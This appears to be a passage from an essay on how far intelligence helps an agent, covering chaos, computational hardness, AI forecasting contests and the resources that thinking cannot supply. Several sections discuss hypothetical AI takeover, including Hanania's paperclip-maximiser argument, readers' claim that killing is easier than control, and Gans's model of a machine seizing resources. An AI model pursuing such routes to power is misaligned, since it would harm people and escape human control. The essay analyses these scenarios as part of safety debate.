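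Copying would make it much easier to recognize ability, because the machine would already know what its copies could do. The copies would also collectively keep more of the benefit from their inventions. Trevithick's engine mostly enriched other people, but if one copy invented something useful, the others could use it at once. Data on individual humans may therefore underestimate how much intelligence would benefit such a machine.

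Copies' loyalty to one another is less certain than the second reader assumes. Two copies of a program designed to protect "my budget" would each protect a different budget, so they could end up competing. Copies are more likely to cooperate if their goals refer to the same outcome than if each copy's goals refer to its own situation.

Copies also have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 forecasters each make errors with a standard deviation of 10 units. If their errors are independent, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it is about 7, and if the forecasters are identical, it stays at 10. Developers could reduce this problem by giving copies different information or training, but the more the copies differ, the harder it is to know what each can do and whether they still have the same goals.

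So copying would narrow the gap between an individual and a group for work the copies could do among themselves, but much less for power that depends on human consent. A million copies could divide up a research project or write to every voter in a country, but they could not elect one of themselves president unless people let them vote.

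## Are there problems on which more intelligence stops helping?

The returns to intelligence are how much better an agent's outcome becomes when the quality of its thinking improves but its time, data, money and tools stay the same. Running a million copies of a machine doesn't isolate what intelligence contributes, because it adds workers as well as thought.

Strictly speaking, a single kind of problem on which more intelligence does not help would refute the range claim. Such problems are easy to find, but it is harder to say how common they are among the problems people care about, and whether an agent can get what it wants without solving them.

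### Games that nobody can play better

Most adults can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, so a genius can't be any better at avoiding defeat. Draughts is far harder, but Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved it in 2007 and showed that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) uses draughts as an example of a problem that leaves no room for improvement once solved.

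The point at which more intelligence stops helping depends on the goal. A player who only wants to avoid losing can't improve once she plays perfectly. But if she wants to beat as many people as possible, she can still improve by learning which drawn positions tend to confuse them.

### Errors that double

Some systems are unpredictable even to someone who understands them perfectly. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. Suppose the true starting value is 0.3 and a forecaster measures it as 0.301.

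| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.204 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.264 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.056 | forecast useless |

The error doubles at every step, and by the eighth the forecast is near the bottom of the range while the truth is near the top. Scientists call such systems chaotic. If the forecaster measures a thousand times more precisely, the error starts at 0.000001 and takes ten steps to reach 0.001, because doubling ten times multiplies it by 1,024. So he gains only ten steps, and a millionfold improvement would gain only twenty. Better thinking wouldn't extend the forecast, because he already knows the rule and makes no arithmetic mistakes.

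In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore predict the whole future. Even a superintelligent machine would fall far short of this, because quantum physics rules out perfectly precise measurement and chaos makes small errors grow. Weather simulations, the standard example, predict fairly well for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the same place.

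Some things about a chaotic system are still predictable. For almost any starting value, the numbers in the example spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the forecaster can expect about a quarter of them to fall below 0.25. He could also control the system without predicting it far ahead. If he could measure the value at each step to within 0.001 and nudge it back towards the path he wanted, the error would stay small. But he would have to keep measuring and nudging, and another agent might be pushing the other way.

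Single neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects what people do. If the effect is large, even a superintelligent machine would struggle to predict one person's choices precisely enough to control them for long. Persuasion doesn't need such precision, because a campaign can succeed by slightly changing most voters' views.

### Problems that grow too fast

The halting problem has no general solution, but many other problems are solvable in principle but take too long to solve. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The table shows how long a computer checking a billion trips a second would need to check every possible trip.

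| Cities | Possible round trips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 15 | 44 billion | 44 seconds |
| 20 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 million years |

If a computer takes two years to check every trip through 20 cities, a computer a thousand times faster could check every trip through only 22 cities in the same time. Steven Pinker made a similar point about science in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would barely help. A scientist has to know which tiny fraction of the theories to search.

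Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the problems agents face are rarely as hard as complexity theory suggests, and so rejects some writers' inference that computational difficulty will keep AI from doing much better than people. Complexity theorists usually study the worst case and require an exact answer. But programmers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, using methods that rule out vast numbers of routes without checking each one. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

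An agent can also change the problem. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots that navigate worse than people until someone paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor. Such changes take materials and permission as well as thought, but a more intelligent agent is more likely to think of them.

Gwern adds that a small advantage on one task can have large consequences. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each point has about an 84 per cent chance of winning the majority of points in a 101-point match. So an agent in a contest needs to be only somewhat better than its rival, even if it is far from perfect.

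Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that computational hardness is a firmer basis than "intelligence" for judging what AI can and cannot do. Hardness has a precise definition, but people often know only that a problem is hard for the methods they have tried. Much encryption depends on such problems. In December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption systems in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that one discovery, made by Anthropic's models, was a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption. The method can't yet break anything in practice, but better thinking can sometimes overcome what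 looked like a limit on computation.

### Hanania's argument from diminishing returns

The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, argues that intelligence quickly stops helping with most problems because they are either too easy or too hard. Someone who understands that 5 × 5 = 25 wouldn't understand it better by being smarter. One of his hard problems is how the United States could bring democracy to China. He expects a person with an IQ of 120 to give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He says the same about predicting world output in 2250. He also thinks no amount of intelligence, at least on the scales we are used to, could make Xi Jinping resign and move to America.

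Hanania thinks we overestimate intelligence because we pay attention to the narrow band of tasks that some people can do and others can't, such as finishing a degree or writing a great novel. He suspects that far more tasks are possible for everyone or for no one.

He applies this to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. To take over the world by political scheming, it would need to predict how people and institutions affect one another. Doubling a group from three people to six raises the number of pairs from 3 to 15, and the machine would have to deal with whole countries. A chess program can practise on a perfect copy of chess, but the machine would have only an imperfect model of the world, which it couldn't test thoroughly without already having some control over the world. It could instead improvise one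 step at a time, but each step would be harder than the last and would give its opponents more time to react.

Hanania says he is a novice on AI and has little confidence in his argument. The economist Tyler Cowen largely agreed with it in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk*. He called it a Hayekian point, a reference to Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner could gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

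The weakest step is inferring that more intelligence wouldn't help with a problem because no human can solve it. No chimpanzee can do long division, so comparing the cleverest chimpanzees with the rest might suggest that intelligence is useless for it, yet humans can do it. Counting the problems on which more intelligence doesn't help is also a poor way to measure how much intelligence matters. There are endless sums that everyone can already do, but doing them better would change few people's lives.

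### Another route to the goal

Hanania's readers mostly disputed his assumption that the machine would have to win power through politics. It might be able to kill people, or threaten to, without understanding their institutions. One reader compared this to a president who can launch nuclear weapons without modelling the millions of people they would kill. The reader also noted that a driver can get from Los Angeles to New York without predicting what everyone else on the road will do, because she only has to watch the cars near her and correct her course.

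Another reader agreed that intelligence has diminishing returns but thought they varied by field. He doubted that even a being with an IQ of 1,000 could solve the three-body problem (predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity). But he expected such a being to do extremely well running a hedge fund, and to use the money to hire people for whatever it couldn't do itself.

Hanania accepted much of this in a follow-up. He said the most important argument he had received was that killing is easier than control. He also said that complexity now seemed the wrong way to think about the problem.

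The concession was right, but the reply works only for goals that can be reached another way. A machine that wants people out of its way may have many ways to achieve that. One that wants China to become a stable democracy can't do it by killing everybody, and one that wants to know world output in 2250 can't substitute money for the answer. An agent free to choose its means can therefore avoid many problems on which more intelligence doesn't help, but not if its task is to solve those problems.

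Other readers stressed speed. One said he would never lose a game of noughts and crosses, but a machine a million times faster would beat him if he had to play a million games in a week. Pinker doubted that speed alone was enough. Albert Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein might only have reached the same conclusion sooner. Pinker also noted that science has to wait for experiments. Hanania considered Pinker's argument a better version of his own, though he thought it was a reason to expect a dangerous machine later rather than never.

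### Which subjects can experts learn to predict?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala uses research on human experts to examine the limits of prediction. Experts become reliable when their field has stable patterns and they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never find out. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, experienced experts were no better at long-range political prediction than people who simply read newspapers.

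The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They asked readers to imagine the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people may be far from reaching them. Weather forecasting once relied mostly on guesswork but became reliable as meteorologists developed better theories. According to Klein, people imagining how events might unfold can usually handle only about three causes and six stages. A machine could handle thousands. Even when nobody can foresee a shock such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, a good forecaster may be able to predict what governments will do next.

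This is a good reason not to treat the failure of human experts as proof that a subject is unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein could still be right about forecasts decades ahead. A machine that can handle a thousand causes still has to identify which ones matter and measure them accurately.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests can test whether better thinking helps with political and economic questions. Many use the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. On one common scale, 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. In one such contest, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, according to Sotala, while other forecasters scored 0.37. Always giving the right answer a probability of 65 per cent would score about 0.25, and always giving it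 57 per cent would score about 0.37.

Sotala reports that superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than others were about events 100 days away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives 60 days instead of 100 for telling apart events that would and wouldn't happen. If the main difficulty for ordinary forecasters were errors that keep doubling over time, forecasting three times as far ahead would have taken an enormous gain in precision, so many of their mistakes were probably avoidable. But superforecasters also worked hard and shared information in teams, so intelligence explains only part of their lead.

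Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at political forecasting, where they thought such humans were already close to the limit. AI was still behind at about that time. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, with lower scores being better, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

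Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update them. The institute adjusts for differences between old and new questions but admits that this becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. An earlier model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price by August 2026. The 527 include the superforecasters, so the finding doesn't show that humans have an advantage.

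Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the problem of old human forecasts, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. A score below zero means the professionals won.

| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
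| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to tell the teams apart, although the four best individual forecasters were all human. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a separate contest with hundreds of entrants. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

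Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, seem harder for AI. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at answering them. Governments need answers to questions like these when they choose policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, because machines have drawn level with humans but not meaningfully outperformed them. This doesn't yet show that they were right about the limit. If humans and machines are both near it, their scores should stay close together, but if machines are only passing through the human level, they should soon pull ahead. The difference between the bot team's two scores in 2026 is too small to tell which is happening.

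### Beyond the human range

Even where a genius does no better than an ordinary clever person, a much more capable mind might. Suppose a problem requires keeping eight causes in mind at once, and people can manage between two and four. Everyone will fail, so more intelligence will seem not to help within the human range, but a mind that can manage eight will succeed. We also can't extend a trend on the IQ scale very far, because the scale ranks people against one another. On the usual bell curve, an IQ of 200 would occur about once in 76 billion people, and an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning.

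Returns can also diminish without ever reaching a limit. Yampolskiy gives the example of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number you choose even though each term is smaller than the last. The sum grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10.

Under other assumptions, intelligence does have a limit. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, considers a mind with an intelligence of 1 that can design a mind with an intelligence of 2. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and resources stay fixed, the next minds reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and none passes 4. Nobody knows whether designing minds follows either pattern.

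We therefore need to know why the returns are flat to judge whether more intelligence would help. A better mind may succeed where people fail because they all have small working memories or have missed the same idea, but it will fail too if the answer depends on details that nobody can measure. Both reasons probably apply to forecasting world output in 2250. A better mind might make a better forecast than any economist, but it would still have to guess which wars and inventions the next two centuries will bring.

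## Which tasks need resources that thinking cannot supply?

An agent can know exactly what to do and still be unable to do it. The shipwrecked doctor knew she needed a transfusion, but no further insight would have given her a donor. Blood was a complementary resource, meaning something a task needs besides thinking. Most practical tasks need several such resources, so the sufficiency claim depends on whether a sufficiently intelligent agent could always get them or manage without them.

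### Five kinds of complementary resource

- Data and experiments. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Time. Anyone who wants to know whether a drug given to children protects them at sixty has to wait for the children to grow old.
- Materials and energy. Lifting a tonne of steel to the top of a 100-metre tower takes at least 0.27 kilowatt-hours. A better crane wastes less energy, but it can't go below this minimum, and the builder still needs the steel.
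- Bodies and practised skill. A surgeon who joins the ends of a cut artery needs steady hands that have done it many times before.
- Standing. A law student may write a better judgment than the judge, but the prisoner goes free only if the judge signs it.

Better thinking can reduce how much of these resources a task needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect in a standard trial, researchers need about 400 people in each group if the drug improves patients' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 25 if it improves them by 0.8. A chemist who designs a much more effective drug therefore reduces the data needed to test it.

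Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a very intelligent mind could learn from little data. He once suggested that such a mind, watching a webcam film of a falling apple, would be considering Einstein's general theory of relativity by the third frame. Even if he is right, the film would give the mind no reason to believe Einstein's theory over Newton's, because the two make almost identical predictions about a falling apple and no webcam could detect the difference. The mind would need a far more precise measurement to confirm Einstein's theory.

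### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing shows how much a complementary resource can slow a project down. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. If a share *x* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes *s* times faster, then:

total speed-up = 1 / (*x* + (1 − *x*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the total speed-up cannot exceed 1/*x*. One online commenter who applied the law to intelligence gave the limit as 1/(1 − *x*), which would be right only if *x* were the share that can go faster.

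Take a project with 40 days of thinking and 60 days of experiments.

| | Days of thinking | Days of experiments | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Unlimited speed of thought | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Thinking ten times faster, fewer experiments | 4 | 20 | 24 | 4.2 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, making it infinitely fast saves only four more days. Choosing experiments well enough to finish them in 20 days instead of 60 saves 40 days. Better thinking can therefore keep saving time after extra speed stops helping, if it changes what the team has to do.

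Money can also reduce the time spent on experiments. Suppose the 60 days consist of six experiments of ten days each. If none depends on the others, six laboratories could run them all at once, and the project would take 14 days with tenfold faster thinking. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the team normally has to run them in order. But if each has only two possible results, and the team needs only to know the result to set up the next one, it could run all 63 experiments that might turn out to be relevant at once. That would also take ten days, though the team would use only six of the results and discard the other 57.

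Amdahl's law applies to work that would get done eventually anyway. The sufficiency claim depends less on speed than on whether a better thinker would succeed where others would never finish, which the law doesn't cover.

### The pace of events

Pinker argues that because experiments are slow, a fast machine would not soon know everything. In his view, an intelligent system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, at the pace of physical events. Reading the whole internet would not be enough, because it contains only finite data.

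Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is much more optimistic about AI but accepts a similar point. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, who are little use once there are no more planes for them to fly. He lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and each experiment may depend on the last.
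- Missing data, as in particle physics.
- Complexity that makes some systems unpredictable.
- Constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

More funding can ease the other shortages, for example by letting a laboratory collect more data, but it cannot remove unpredictability or physical limits such as the speed of light.

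Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of the other limits over time. Researchers might replace slow animal experiments with tests on cells, build a bigger particle accelerator, or help improve the clinical trial system. He guesses that powerful AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. But he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

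There is some evidence that biology lacks ideas more than it lacks experiments. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A small number of researchers also make many of the major discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that better thinking could have produced sooner. We can't infer from it how common such cases are, because we don't have a list of the discoveries that still can't be made without more data. Successful researchers also tend to attract more money and better equipment, so their repeated success may not be due to skill alone.

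In research on ageing, a better measurement might shorten the wait for results without removing it. Amodei suggests that the most important need may be a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait decades to see whether a treatment worked. They could look for one in stored blood samples from people who have since died, because those people's lifespans are already known. But a measure that predicted lifespan in untreated people might fail in people taking a new drug, so someone would eventually have to check it against how long the treated people lived.

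One reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided. Usually nobody can, but this uncertainty doesn't support the sufficiency claim, which requires a way around every limit between an agent and a solvable problem.

### Faster coding and slower releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has already made one part of the work much faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

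| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the need for people to review and combine the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, where 0 means not at all.

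To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that AI output *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally. Economists' standard formula then gives:

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If people's effort stays the same, doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent. Even an unlimited increase would add very little more. As in Amdahl's law, the slow part limits the whole, although here the quantity of AI output changes, not just its speed.

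This is good evidence that a large gain on one task can bring a small gain overall, but weaker evidence about the limits of thinking, because reviewing code is itself mostly thinking. A more capable system might also do the reviewing, which would move the bottleneck elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues also did not assign the tools at random, could judge quality only indirectly, and left out software that companies write for their own use.

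Their findings about users point to a different limit, which is attention. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. But even excellent programmers can't add hours to their users' days, so every app has to compete for limited attention.

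### Hands in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether good advice is enough when people have to do laboratory work themselves. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biological tasks. They randomly assigned about half to use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

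So few people finished that the trial could have missed a considerable effect in either direction. It also used models from mid-2025, and it can't separate the effects of poor advice from those of a lack of hands-on practice. But it does show that a model's high scores on written biology tests are a poor guide to what a beginner can do with its help.

### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, we can measure how much material an advantage in skill can replace. Players traditionally value a knight at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and its developers have trained versions of it to start games with pieces missing. In blitz games each player has only a few minutes, while slow games can take hours.

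| Program starts without | Opponent | Speed | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, then world number two | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen (opponent starts without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster aged 60 | Slow | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players at an event in Jerusalem | Slow | Won 22–9 |

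The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports the first Nakamura result, and grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports the second in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Xiong won a prize for his victory, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that no other master who tried achieved even an equal score.

Skill can therefore make up for much more material than most players would have guessed. Training the program for the handicap also helped. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, which also covers the Benjamin match, reports that the ordinary program, playing without a knight, lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara in fast games in March 2024. A version trained for such games later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5.

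The program's advantage shrinks when its opponents have more time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the program's results in slow and blitz games that it started without a rook, and estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. Between two ordinary players, the stronger would score about 97 per cent of the points with a lead that large. In slow games, the project expects the program to break even without a rook against players rated about 2,400, and without a knight against players rated about 2,600. Magnus Carlsen was rated 2,833 in early 2025, so the best humans should still win both kinds of match.

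The program can recover from a missing rook only because its opponents make mistakes. In Jerusalem, no opponent who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another chess program. Against perfect play it would almost certainly lose. This makes chess a useful comparison for business, war and politics, where opponents also make mistakes, but a poor one for engineering, where there is no opponent whose mistakes could make up for missing material. A bridge that needs 100 tonnes of steel won't stand up with 60.

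The program needs some pieces to win, even against weak opponents, because a player with only a king can't checkmate anybody and can at best draw. The games in the table left the program with most of its pieces, so they are evidence about working with fewer resources, not with none.

### Acquiring what is missing

Defenders of the sufficiency claim could reply that an intelligent agent can acquire resources it didn't start with. Humans did, as Yudkowsky's example of guns and money shows. An agent that lacks a laboratory could earn the money to build one.

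This is a strong reply to the view that an agent's starting resources determine what it can ever do. But humans took a very long time to acquire their resources, and they started with bodies that could already gather food and shape stone. The reply works only if every agent has some first step it can take with the resources it already has.

The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a simple model of this problem. It describes an imaginary world with no law:

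- People differ in strength, from 0 to 1, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking it costs nothing.
- *f*(*s*) is the amount that people of strength *s* own.
- A machine starts with no resources and a strength of 0.
- *c*(*y*) is the amount the machine must spend to reach strength *y*.

At strength *y*, the machine has taken everything owned by people weaker than *y*, so what it keeps after paying for its strength is:

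∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

Suppose everyone owns the same amount and the total is 1. The machine then holds *y* before costs, and the outcome depends on the price of strength.

| Cost of reaching strength *y* | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.4*y*² | The machine takes everything and keeps 0.6 after costs. |
| *y*² | It stops at a strength of 0.5 and keeps 0.25, because further strength would cost more than it brought in. |
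| 0.01 + 0.4*y*² | It never starts, because it needs 0.01 before it can take anything and has nothing. |

In the last case, full strength would be very profitable, but the machine can't reach it. A gift of slightly more than 0.01 would let it take everything. Gans therefore concludes that a machine with nothing can take over only if the first step requires no resources. He notes that philosophers usually assume it could persuade people or trade services with them.

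A machine that can already use the internet could plausibly earn its first money without spending any. It could write software or translate documents, though it would need a person or firm to receive the payment. Some people expect it to go further and break into computers or telephone millions of people at once. A sceptic can answer that companies already block suspicious traffic, people ignore most unwanted calls, and defenders will have powerful AI too. How well this answer works depends on whether the defenders keep up with the attackers.

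Gans's model makes the later steps look too easy. It rules out coalitions, so a million weak people can't unite against a machine that is stronger than each of them. In the model, the strong also do nothing while the machine robs the weak, although the rules would let the strong rob the machine. In reality, people often respond to a growing threat by joining forces, so an agent might do better by trading with people than by robbing them.

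Gans argues that a machine might avoid seeking the power to take others' resources. He assumes that it could gain this power only by building another AI that specialises in it. The new AI would be stronger than the machine and have a different goal, so it could take the machine's resources as easily as a human's. The machine would therefore choose not to build it, and would have to get everything through voluntary trade. Gans acknowledges that this argument fails if a machine can improve itself while keeping its original goal.

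### What other people must grant

An intelligent agent can buy, invent or earn some resources, but others exist only because people grant them. A banknote, for example, is worth something only as long as other people accept it, so nobody could invent money alone on an island. A gun, by contrast, fires regardless of what people think of its maker.

| Resource | How an agent could get it | Can other people withdraw it? |
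|---|---|---|
| Steel or electricity | Buying it or producing it | They can cut off supplies, unless the agent produces its own |
| A better measuring instrument | Inventing it | They can confiscate the instrument, but the agent still knows how it works |
| Surgical skill | Practising, or hiring a surgeon | The surgeon can resign, but the agent's own skill remains |
| A reputation for honesty | Keeping promises over time | Yes, whenever they stop believing it |
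| A medical licence or an elected office | Meeting the conditions and being chosen | Yes, under whatever rules apply |

An agent that buys what it needs also depends on other people's cooperation, because sellers have to accept its money and courts have to uphold its ownership. A bank can freeze its account overnight. Gans mentions proposals to bar AI systems from owning property, which would make it harder for them to build up resources even by honest trade.

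Pinker thinks a hostile machine would be "an impotent brain in a vat" because it would need people's help to get control of the processors, power and robots required to improve itself. His argument is strongest before the machine controls its own mines, factories and power stations, since after that it would no longer need people to supply these resources. Even before then, people might supply them willingly because the machine was useful to them.

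Some goals would still require other people to grant something freely. An agent that wants to govern a country may be able to seize power without winning any votes, but if it wants people to choose it freely, even a well-planned coup won't achieve that. A patient's informed consent and a friend's forgiveness must also be given freely. Thinking may make the agent better at explaining, apologising and earning trust, so the range claim can still hold for these tasks, but the decision remains with the other person.

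Even a highly persuasive agent could get every patient to consent only if, for each patient, there were some argument or appeal that would change their mind. The agent's intelligence does not guarantee that such an appeal exists. If the agent used lies or threats, it might get a signature on the consent form, but it would not have the patient's informed consent.
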